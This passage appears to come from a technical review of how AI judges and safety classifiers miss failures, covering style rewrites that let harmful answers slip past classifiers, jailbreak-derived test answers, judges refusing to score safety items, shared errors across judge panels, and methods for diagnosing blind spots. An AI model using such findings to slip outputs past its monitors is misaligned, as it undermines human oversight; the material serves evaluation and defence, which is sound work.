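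The judge scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalised its replies. Reviewers eventually confirmed 30 failure patterns across the batches. The rubric had no category for half of them, such as problems with tracking the cart, waiting for confirmation before placing an order, recovering from a misunderstanding, or handling allergies.

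In one scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. The judge recorded problems in this group of scenarios under "brand voice", its loosest category.

This happened throughout the set of 220 conversations described earlier, in which the gate did not use the judge's scores or its 125 notes about suspected bugs. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with order confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, each time because the agent gave no response. It passed all 144 conversations in which the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem.

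Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failure lay mostly in how the system handled the judge's observations, and much less in what the judge could detect. The claim about handling is well supported, because showing that the gate didn't use its input doesn't require human labels, but the claim about detection is less certain because they didn't have people verify the judge's 125 notes. The judge flagged a suspected bug in 57% of the 220 conversations. Two people independently read a sample of 80 conversations from the agent's test corpus, and one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). If that sample resembles the 220, most of the judge's notes were false alarms or described defects that both readers missed. Connecting the notes to the gate would have failed more than half of the conversations, and how many of them should have failed is unknown.

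The study covers one product for one brand, and the batches are small. A single analyst did the labelling behind the most striking result, 0 of 23, and Zhang and colleagues had not yet had a second person repeat it. These limits don't undermine the basic finding that people saw many problems where the evaluator had recorded no failures, but the exact rates shouldn't be applied to other agents.

### Safety judges and a change of style

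Many safety judges come with a published accuracy figure based on human labels. A developer who relies on that figure assumes the judge will do equally well on the developer's own outputs. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested this assumption with four open safety classifiers and 100 chatbot answers, half of which a majority of three human annotators had labeled harmful.

They had a language model rewrite each answer as a bulleted list, as formal news or as a story, while keeping its meaning. A person who labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels agreed with them at least 99% of the time. The classifiers were less consistent:

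| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original style | Harmful answers missed, story style |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier went from missing 6 of the 50 harmful answers to missing 18 when they were in story form. Bulleted lists barely changed its results, so a developer who tested it only on lists would not have found this weakness. LLaMA Guard missed slightly fewer harmful answers in story form but wrongly flagged 18% of the harmless ones, up from 12%. Deliberate tampering with the answers worsened the results of some of the classifiers even more than a change of style did.

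With only 50 harmful answers, each one moves the miss rate by two points, so the smaller differences may mean little. The classifiers are also several generations old, but the problem isn't specific to them. A judge's sensitivity on last year's outputs may not hold for a new model that writes differently, and checking this requires people to label some of the new model's outputs.

### Human labels on flagged answers only

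*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) has far more human labels (6,642) and reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that safety judges do little better than chance in adversarial tests. The labelled answers came from four open models responding to harmful requests, often after an attempt to get around their safeguards. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside annotators to label the rest. They checked 90 of the outside assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

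On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges tested were often about as accurate as guessing. The HarmBench classifier had been 83% accurate on the original answers in Eiras and colleagues' test, but here it scored 45% on one model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful didn't solve the problem.

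The researchers ran a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, over all the answers and sent only the ones it flagged to human annotators. They explain that most of the others were refusals or irrelevant text, and that labelling them would have used up the budget. This is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but it introduces verification bias. The labels can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, and they show the other four judges' misses only among answers that StrongREJECT flagged.

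The selection also makes the task harder, because the filter removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, and left harmless answers that one judge had already misclassified. Near-chance accuracy on those answers is a problem for anyone who has to decide borderline cases, but the judges might do better across everything a model writes.

The evidence about false alarms is stronger. Annotators rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers they checked harmful, or 22%, so nearly four in five of those flags were wrong. (The paper prints the harmful share as 78%, which doesn't fit its counts.) False alarms matter especially when researchers collect many answers to the same request and count the model as unsafe if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, assuming its mistakes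 are independent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. If a judge flags 40% of answers and half of those flags are correct, the corrected rate is 20%. This removes the false alarms but leaves out any harmful answers among the 60% that the judge passed, so the true rate could be higher. Checking even a small random sample of the passed answers would have shown how much higher.

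### Judges that rarely give a low score

Some judges miss failures because they rarely give low scores. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested judges on a pool of 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. The judges rated qualities such as empathy and crisis handling from 0 to 5, and a score below a set threshold counted as a failure.

Of seven open-weight models tested as judges, Gemma 4 26B did best, catching 31% of the failures. Qwen3 14B caught 2%, and Qwen3 8B and Phi-4 caught none, because all three gave nearly every message a score of 4 or 5.

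In this comparison, however, a "failure" was a message that three commercial models had given a low average score. The percentages measure agreement with those models, even where a psychologist had also rated the messages. The result for Qwen3 14B is still hard to dismiss, because the model flagged only 0.5% of the messages and a judge can't catch more failures than it flags. Even if only 5% of the messages were real failures, it could have caught at most a tenth of them.

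The commercial models also disagreed with each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated 31% of responses to a crisis as failures, GPT-5.4 mini 27% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 10%. These rates can't show which model was right. For about 11 such responses, the psychologist's ratings averaged almost two points lower than Gemini's, which suggests that Gemini was too lenient, although the sample is very small.

Keeman and Keeman then trained Gemma to imitate a weighted blend of the three commercial judges, with weights that took account of the psychologist's ratings. Training raised the share of failures identified by the blend that Gemma also caught from 22% to 49%. They acknowledge that this measures how well Gemma learned the blend and doesn't validate its scores against human judgment. Gemma also learned to be too generous where all three commercial judges were.

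### When the judge gives no score

A judge can also leave failures out of the results by refusing to score them. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to rate their model's answers to a set of Portuguese test questions, six of which concerned safety. Claude refused to score any answer to two of these six. The refusals were returned as normal responses rather than errors, so the evaluation software averaged the other four scores and reported the result as the safety score.

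The same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier result files, for every model. Nobody had noticed, because the averages looked normal. Menezes and colleagues now report how many answers each average includes and how often the judge refused.

The final model averaged 9 out of 10 on the four safety questions that Claude scored, but two others had no score. The average over all six would have been 6.3 if both had earned the lowest score, 1, and 9.3 if both had earned 10. Without another way to mark those two questions, the report can only give that range.

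The two missing questions are also unlikely to be typical. Claude probably refused them because of what they asked, so they may be among the most sensitive in the set. An average over the other four could therefore be misleading, and the same problem could remain with many more questions, so human review is especially useful for the items a judge refuses. A team can't count the refusals as failures of the target, since the judge refused regardless of the target's answer.

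Scores can be missing because of formatting errors as well as refusals. In Keeman and Keeman's screen, Llama 3.1 8B returned a readable set of scores for only 22% of the messages it judged, mostly because it couldn't follow the required format. If formatting errors are more likely on long or complicated transcripts, dropping those cases will bias the result too.

### Reviewers miss failures too

Two people read the transcripts of the 80 conversations with the ordering agent, without seeing the judge's scores or notes. In 72 conversations, they agreed on whether there was a defect, but most of that agreement came from the 64 in which neither found one. Both found a defect in the other 8. In the 8 conversations where they disagreed, one person found a defect in 7 and the other found one in 1. According to Zhang and colleagues, 7 of the 8 disagreements were real defects that one person had missed.

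Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. The same calculation here gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 conversations with defects, of which one reader found nearly nine in ten and the other just over half. This estimate assumes that the two readers miss defects independently. If a defect is subtle enough for one careful reader to miss, the other will probably miss it too, so the real number is likely higher.

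When reviewers miss failures, the judge looks better than it is. In the earlier example, reviewers found 4 failures in 200 passed outputs, which led to a sensitivity estimate of 43%. If they recognise only half the failures they read, the 980 passed outputs contain about 39 failures instead of 20, and the judge's sensitivity is 28%. The correction for sampling can't detect this, and neither can the methods that Lee and colleagues recommend, which treat human labels as the truth.

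Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The psychologist in Keeman and Keeman's study, who had helped design the rating scheme, recognised that his medical background made him lenient about advice that stopped short of a specific dosage, and that he tolerated more emotional closeness from a chatbot when the user was in acute crisis. He gave full marks to one reply about tapering off an antidepressant, which the judges scored 1 or 2. Keeman and Keeman followed whichever was stricter, the judges on these points and the psychologist on empathy. That may be sensible for a screening tool, but their reference standard therefore combines human judgment with the developers' decision about when to overrule it.

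Sometimes a human label is wrong because the question has no settled answer. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) gave three models an ambiguous reference to "the previous instruction". Two took it to mean one instruction and the third chose another. The correct response, according to the answer key, was to point out the ambiguity, and Reynolds labelled all three responses as capability failures. A judge agreed with two of those labels, but Reynolds later concluded that the evidence didn't support them, so the agreement isn't evidence that the judge was accurate.

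### High agreement with few failures caught

When failures are rare, high agreement with human labels can hide missed failures, just as high accuracy did in the first section's table. The psychologist marked 12 of 173 messages as showing signs of a crisis. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with him on 165 of the 173, or 95%, but missed 3 of the 12 he had marked. A judge that never reported a crisis would have agreed with him 93% of the time.

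Reynolds found a more extreme case in a set of 54 model outputs. A judge matched the human labels for safety risk 72% of the time, while answering "no risk" to everything would have matched 80%. The judge identified none of the 11 outputs labelled as risky, even though its instructions included the expected behaviour for each item. In a repeat with other judges, one matched the human labels for task completion 78% of the time, compared with 67% for a constant answer. But it never used the label "partial success", so it missed all 11 outputs that humans had labelled that way.

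The sample is small, with 54 outputs from 18 test items, and Reynolds wrote the items and all the labels. For several of the labels, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the judge did better than always giving the same answer.

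## Finding out why the evaluator misses a failure class

Once probes or human reviewers have shown that a judge misses a failure class, the right fix depends on the cause. If the judge never receives the relevant log, a new rubric won't help. Sending it the log won't help either if the program that reads the judge's verdicts ignores them.

There are five common causes, and a developer can test for each by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same:

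| Cause | What to change | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence isn't in the view | Add the missing material | The judge flags faulty cases more often than their originals |
| The judge lacks the knowledge or skill | Have the judge do the task itself, and mark its work with checks it never sees | The judge gets the task wrong too |
| The judge has a fixed idea of what counts as failure | State a different definition, then repeat it with neutral labels | Verdicts barely change until the labels are neutral |
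| The rubric has no category for the fault | Add one | The fault gets a low score of its own |
| Nothing acts on the verdict | Replace the judge's verdict with a "fail" by hand | The output still passes |

A blind spot is *structural* if rerunning the evaluator never removes it and only changing the part responsible does. Any of the five causes can produce a structural blind spot. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives an example from question answering. Judges that grade only against a reference answer give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several versions of the judge doesn't remove this error, because every version uses the same incomplete reference.

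Several causes can be present at once. If the judge lacks the evidence and the rubric also lacks a category for the failure, fixing only one may change nothing, so the developer should keep each repair in place while testing the next.

### Evidence missing from the view

A judge that reads only supplied text can't inspect an agent's files, database records or the results of running its code (*Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026). To test whether this explains a miss, a developer can add the missing material and rerun the same judge on the same cases, as the clinical study of planted faults did with its four views.

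Kumar and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind described here, using seven public datasets that covered answers drawn from retrieved passages, news summaries, translations, claim checking, instruction following and arithmetic. In the main comparisons, a judge scored the same outputs with and without seeing the material the outputs had to respect, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

The clearest result comes from a benchmark of 1,100 labelled claims, on which three judges barely beat chance without the source document. Showing them the document raised their balanced accuracies from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its balanced accuracy without the document was only 0.012 higher. The three judges cover a narrow range of models, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out another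 model doing better without the source.

On news summaries, the lack of the source article caused false alarms instead of misses. Gemini flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences and 80% of the correct ones without the article, compared with 84% and 31% with it. A team that measured only sensitivity would have concluded that the article made the judge worse.

Sensitivity can also rise because the evaluator flags more text, whether or not it contains errors. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source belonging to a different question, it found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source. But its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, so it was mostly just flagging more. With the right source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. A developer who adds a log to the evaluator's input could therefore try an irrelevant log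 of the same length as a control.

A correct reference answer is a risky substitute for the source. Giving the judge a human-written summary alongside the news article raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%, probably because it treated anything the summary left out as unsupported. But on questions with only one right answer, a reference worked better than the source.

The judge kept 98% of its recall when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the text, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 5 points. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false alarms by about 14%.

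If missing evidence is the cause, giving the judge the source should help most with errors that can't be seen in the output alone. Kumar and colleagues classified 49 types of error by where the evidence lay before scoring them, and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between this classification and the improvement in recall. This support is fragile, because the correlation drops to 0.58, below the 0.6 threshold they had set, without two translation datasets in which the source made the judge worse.

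Sometimes the judge has the evidence but doesn't use it. Giving the judge the source document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, which suggests that it couldn't make use of so much text. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that the best amount of text to show a judge also depends on the fault. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at noticing stalled work or omitted evidence when they judged small pieces of a research agent's output, but better at noticing that it had drifted off topic when they judged the whole.

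The Kumar results warrant caution. All three authors work for a company, Hosho. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the bar. They kept the record of the predictions in an unpublished private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers can't confirm that the predictions came before the results. Several results, including those on news summaries and the wrong source, rely on a small language model to match the judge's complaints to the marked errors. On the retrieved-passage answers, a stricter matching rule removes the gain in errors found. The results on the 1,100 claims don't use this matching step, so they deserve more weight.

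### Acting on feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

Kumar and colleagues also tested what happens when a system revises its work to satisfy a judge with an inadequate view. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions containing 1,664 requirements that a program could check, such as limits on length or format. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised each response, the model that wrote it revised it once, and the program counted how many requirements the new version met.

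| Feedback | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Judge saw only the response | 70% |
| No judge, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The program's own list of unmet requirements | 90% |

Feedback from the judge that saw only the response led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements and break 331 that they had already met. With a bare instruction to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had wrongly complained about the requirement that the model then broke. The other 146 were side effects of edits made for other reasons. Over three rounds of feedback on a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

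This was an unusually severe handicap, because the judge wasn't given the user's request. In a more realistic follow-up, it was given the request but not the requirements on format and wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. Acting on its feedback still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points. The follow-up was exploratory, but two repeats gave almost the same figure.

The evidence that bad feedback is worse than none comes only from instruction following. On arithmetic, an instruction to revise without any feedback did the most harm, cutting correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the problem left 85% correct. On question answering, the two conditions were too close to tell apart.

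Giving the judge the missing material didn't guarantee useful feedback either. After seeing the arithmetic problems, Gemini still failed to improve the solutions, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the number correct by almost 6 points.

### Missing knowledge or skill

A judge may have the whole transcript and still lack a fact it needs to grade it. A developer can test for this by supplying the fact. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, did this with 194 English prompts containing slang or references to events from after July 2024, close to the judges' training cutoffs. Annotators wrote the prompts so that determining whether they were safe required understanding the new term. A short explanation of the term raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Explanations taken from other prompts made little difference,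 so the improvement came from the relevant fact, not the longer prompt.

Skill is harder to supply, but a developer can check for it by asking the judge to do the target's task. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tried this with short Python programs. One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, but many programs also merged intervals that did neither, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found the faulty line, described what it did, and gave that as a reason for full marks. In two runs of 96 programs each, 90 and 93 got a high overall score but failed hidden tests.

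Gozel then asked the judge to write the program itself and checked its attempts with the hidden tests. Opus succeeded in one of three attempts. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in all three, and when it was the judge, only 4 of 96 programs got a high score while failing the hidden tests. On a task about parsing durations, Opus failed all three attempts, and when it was the judge, 37 and 41 faulty programs got high scores.

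The probe costs pennies and its logic is sound, but the study provides very little evidence that the probe predicts anything. It used four small tasks, and on two of them the program-writing model made no mistakes for a judge to miss. Haiku's result as a judge comes from a single run. If the two judges were equally able to write the interval program, their combined four successes in six attempts would still split this unevenly 40% of the time. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses evaluators. The study is best read as a demonstration of a useful check and a warning that the more expensive model isn't always the better judge of a particular task.

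A judge can also have the skill and not use it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a way to tell the difference on school maths problems. The judge first commits to its own answer, then accepts the target's answer only if the two match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so if it solves a share a of the problems where the target is wrong,

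share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − a

In Zhou's experiment this ceiling was 7%, and the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When Zhou told the judge to work through the problem while seeing the target's answer, it accepted 71.9%. That is about ten times the ceiling, so a lack of skill can't be the main explanation. Seeing the answer must have influenced the judge's working.

Committing first is a good fix for a judge like this, but it can make things worse when the judge can't do the task. When Gozel applied it to the duration task, Opus committed to a faulty program of its own, and the number of faulty programs with high scores rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

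### A fixed idea of what counts as failure

Developers often write their own definition of failure into the judge's prompt and assume the judge will apply it. Alloula and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 judges, ten general models and three built for safety work. The main dataset had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. People had labelled each prompt by topic and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition.

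One altered definition classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sex as unsafe. Another classified any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral request for information. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow these definitions, but on average they changed about 5%. Removing the original definition barely affected their accuracy, which suggests they were already using their own definitions.

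Two further tests make it unlikely that the judges simply failed to understand the definitions. When Alloula and colleagues defined any mention of a ball sport as unsafe, most judges applied this rule almost perfectly to texts about sport and other harmless subjects. When the researchers kept the altered safety definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have.

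Neutral labels are therefore a good diagnostic test but a less dependable fix. They improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons across the datasets and altered definitions. In one of the other two, it fell from 68% to 49%, about the level of guessing. Alloula and colleagues told the judges to answer without explanation, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer judges that are allowed to reason before answering might adapt better.

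Judges can rely on their own facts, as well as their own definitions, instead of the ones they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked judges to grade by those references. The judges graded much less reliably because they relied on their prior knowledge, and common prompt changes didn't fix this. Overriding a wrong answer key can be useful, but a judge that does so may also override a shop's refund policy if it differs from what most shops do.

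A similar effect may explain an odd result from Kumar and colleagues. When a judge had no source material, hiding the question as well raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. Seeing the question may have led it to produce its own answer and grade against that. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this is only a guess.

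### Missing rubric categories and ignored verdicts

A judge may notice a fault that the rubric has no place for. Its written comments may still describe the fault, as they did for the ordering agent's cart faults in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so a developer can look there.

Adding a category to the rubric helps only if the judge applies it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects cases in which judges overlooked an explicit requirement or substituted their own. One rubric required an agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the requirement as met because it treated the new file as already known. These selected examples don't show how often this happens. But if a judge keeps passing a fault after the rubric names it, the developer should go back to testing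 the judge's skill and biases.

A developer can test whether anything acts on the verdict by writing a failing verdict into the record by hand and checking whether the gate stops the transcript. This test doesn't require a model.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the refund shop's log shows that its agent sometimes pays a customer whose postcode doesn't match the one on their account. The judge passed every such transcript. The shop takes 40 correct refunds and uses a script to change the postcode the customer types, which gives it 40 faulty copies with known labels. In each of five runs, the judge flags the same two faulty copies and their originals. Its paired discrimination, Δ, is therefore zero, and voting across runs can't help because the verdicts are the same each time.

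The judge is given the conversation but not the customer's account record, so it can't check which postcode is right. The shop adds the record to the judge's input. The judge now flags 4 faulty copies and 2 originals, a difference that could easily be chance. The shop keeps the record in the input and continues looking for the cause.

To test for knowledge and skill, the shop shows the same model each conversation up to the moment of payment, along with the account record and the refund procedure, and asks whether the agent should pay. The model is right in 78 of 80 cases, so it can do the task.

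The model might still treat a wrong postcode as too minor to count as a failure. To test this, the shop states the rule in a separate prompt and asks whether the agent broke it, then repeats the question with categories 1 and 2. Both times the model flags 38 faulty copies and 1 original, so it applies the shop's rule when the prompt states it.

The judge's usual rubric covers courtesy, the refund amount, and whether the item was eligible for a refund. When the shop adds a criterion on identity, the judge fails 36 of the faulty copies and 1 original on it.

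**Action.** The dashboard still shows all 40 faulty copies as passing, because the gate uses only the three old items. Once the shop adds the new item to the gate, the gate stops 36 faulty copies and 1 original, and Δ rises to 35/40, or about 0.88.

Adding the account record had seemed to make little difference, so the shop now removes it. Without it, the gate stops 3 faulty copies and 3 originals, and Δ falls back to zero. The judge had needed the record all along, but the gap in the rubric had hidden its effect. The shop puts the record back. Because it used the first 40 pairs to choose its repairs, it tests the repaired system on new pairs and on the real cases from its log.

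## Using a second evaluator, and the problem of shared errors

The shop could also keep its judge as it is, add a second evaluator, and investigate every transcript that either of them flags. This helps only if the second evaluator catches failures that the first one misses. Mahran states the condition in terms of how each evaluator partitions the inputs into cells, the groups it can't tell apart. Two inputs share a cell in the combined partition, which Mahran calls the *join*, only if no evaluator in the set can separate them. A new evaluator therefore improves the set only if it separates two inputs that all the existing ones confuse.

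If the first judge reads only the agent's closing message, it can't detect a skipped identity check, and neither can a second judge from another company that reads the same message, however capable it is. A ten-line script that looks for an entry in the identity log can detect the skipped check, although it would miss every other kind of fault. The script is therefore a much better addition than the second judge, even though it is a much worse evaluator overall.

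The join describes what the evaluators could tell apart together, but a bad voting rule can discard some of that information. If two judges read the closing message and the script reads the log, a majority vote will pass every unchecked refund by two to one. Failing a transcript whenever any evaluator flags it keeps the script's detections but also combines all the evaluators' false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 2% of correct transcripts, together they could wrongly flag as many as 6%.

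### Estimating the failures that both evaluators miss

With two evaluators, the shop might hope to work out how many failures neither of them caught. *Capture-recapture*, the ecologists' method applied earlier to two human readers, seems to offer this. Suppose evaluator A flags 40 real failures, evaluator B flags 50, and 20 are on both lists. B caught 20 of A's 40, or half. If B catches half of all failures, then its 50 are half of the total:

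estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two lists contain 70 different failures, so about 30 seem to have escaped both evaluators.

If there are also 50 failures of a kind that neither evaluator can detect, they appear on neither list, so the counts are still 40, 50 and 20, and the estimate is still 100. But the true total is now 150, and 80 failures have escaped instead of 30. The estimated catch rates are 40% for A and 50% for B, while the true rates are 27% and 33%.

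As with the human readers, the estimate is too low if both evaluators tend to catch the same easy failures. It is too high if they specialise in different ones. An overlap of only 5 would have given a total of 400. People also have to confirm every flag first, because false alarms lengthen the lists without adding much to the overlap. (Ten unnoticed false alarms on each list would raise the estimate to 150, which is right by accident.)

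A third evaluator would let a statistician account for some relationships between pairs of evaluators, but it wouldn't reveal a failure that all three miss. However many evaluators there are, the only count missing from the data is the number of failures that all of them miss.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Latent class models* estimate the prevalence of failures and every evaluator's sensitivity and specificity from the verdicts alone. The correct verdict is called "latent" because nobody observes it. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979 for doctors who assess the same patients. Their procedure starts with a rough guess at the truth for each case, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each assessor's error rates. It then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. An assessor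 who often disagrees with the others ends up with less influence.

Two evaluators can produce four combinations of verdicts on a transcript: both flag it, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The four shares must add up to 1, so in one population they supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns (the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities), so many different answers fit the data equally well. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough if there are two populations.

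A second population, such as refunds from the Christmas rush, gives three more numbers. If the evaluators have the same sensitivity and specificity there, the only new unknown is the second prevalence. That makes six numbers and six unknowns, which is enough to estimate the unknowns if the two prevalences differ and the evaluators do better than chance.

| Design | Numbers in the data | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if errors may be related |
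|---|---|---|---|
| Two evaluators, one population | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Two evaluators, two populations | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Three evaluators, one population | 7 | 7 | 15 |

The third column assumes *conditional independence*, which means that among real failures, knowing A's verdict doesn't help predict B's, and the same holds among correct outputs. Without this assumption, the two-population design has two more unknowns, one for how strongly the evaluators' verdicts are related on failures and one for correct outputs, and six numbers are too few to estimate eight unknowns. Even with the assumption, fitting the model takes all six numbers, so none are left to test whether the assumption is true.

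The method cannot detect a blind spot that both judges share. Suppose 10% of ordinary refunds and 20% of Christmas refunds are failures. In both periods, half of the failures are wrong amounts, and each judge catches 80% of those. The other half are skipped identity checks, which each judge flags 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags correct transcripts. Within each of these groups, the two judges err independently. The verdicts on skipped checks then have the same distribution as the verdicts on correct transcripts, so the model counts the skipped checks as correct. It fits the data perfectly but gives failure rates of 5% and 10%, half the true ones, and puts each judge's sensitivity at 80% when it is 42.5%.

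Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that this weakness is more general, because these models give biased estimates of error rates and prevalence when they assume the wrong relationship between tests. With only a few tests, models that assume different relationships can also fit the data about equally well while implying different error rates, so a developer can't use fit to decide which estimate to believe. The models may still be useful when there is outside evidence that the evaluators err independently, so it matters how often language models make the same mistakes.

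### How often language models make the same mistakes

Correlation between errors quickly reduces the value of a second judge. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same 4% of failures. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss the same 12%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% of the time on the other (349 models). Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%. Some agreement above those rates would be expected even between unrelated people, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a judge that chooses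 the same wrong answer as the model it is evaluating will mark that answer correct. When Kim and colleagues used some of the models to grade the others, the judges gave too much credit to models weaker than themselves, whose wrong answers they often shared, and too little to stronger ones.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same architecture. Two accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for such factors. Models from different companies can make the same errors too. One model from Google and another from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A team that used those two as independent judges would have gained almost nothing on such questions.

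Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy. The basic formula is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly, with unrelated errors, will agree on 82% of them (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed that baseline by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The full version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

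Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models in its band from other developers. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. In a second experiment, nine judges without an answer key marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions, and gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Accurate models also tended to resemble the judges, but with accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that these results are correlations. Proving that similarity causes the higher scores would require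 making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

The models in both studies are now old, but researchers have found the same problem in panels of newer judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided how one sentence relates logically to another. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

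Kohli converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is 9 and ρ is 0.391, which gives 2.18. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more similar judges could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. The formula describes how much an average of the votes varies, so the result doesn't mean that two particular judges could replace the panel.

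*SynthAVE* (2026) made the same calculation for a panel that checked product data, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) made it for judges choosing the better of two answers.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
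| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Treating correlated verdicts as separate evidence can make a small difference between two systems look established. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs of answers from one category of a benchmark, with ten verdicts on each pair. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the samples when they counted the verdicts as 1,000 independent observations, but in only 52% when they counted them as 100 pairs.

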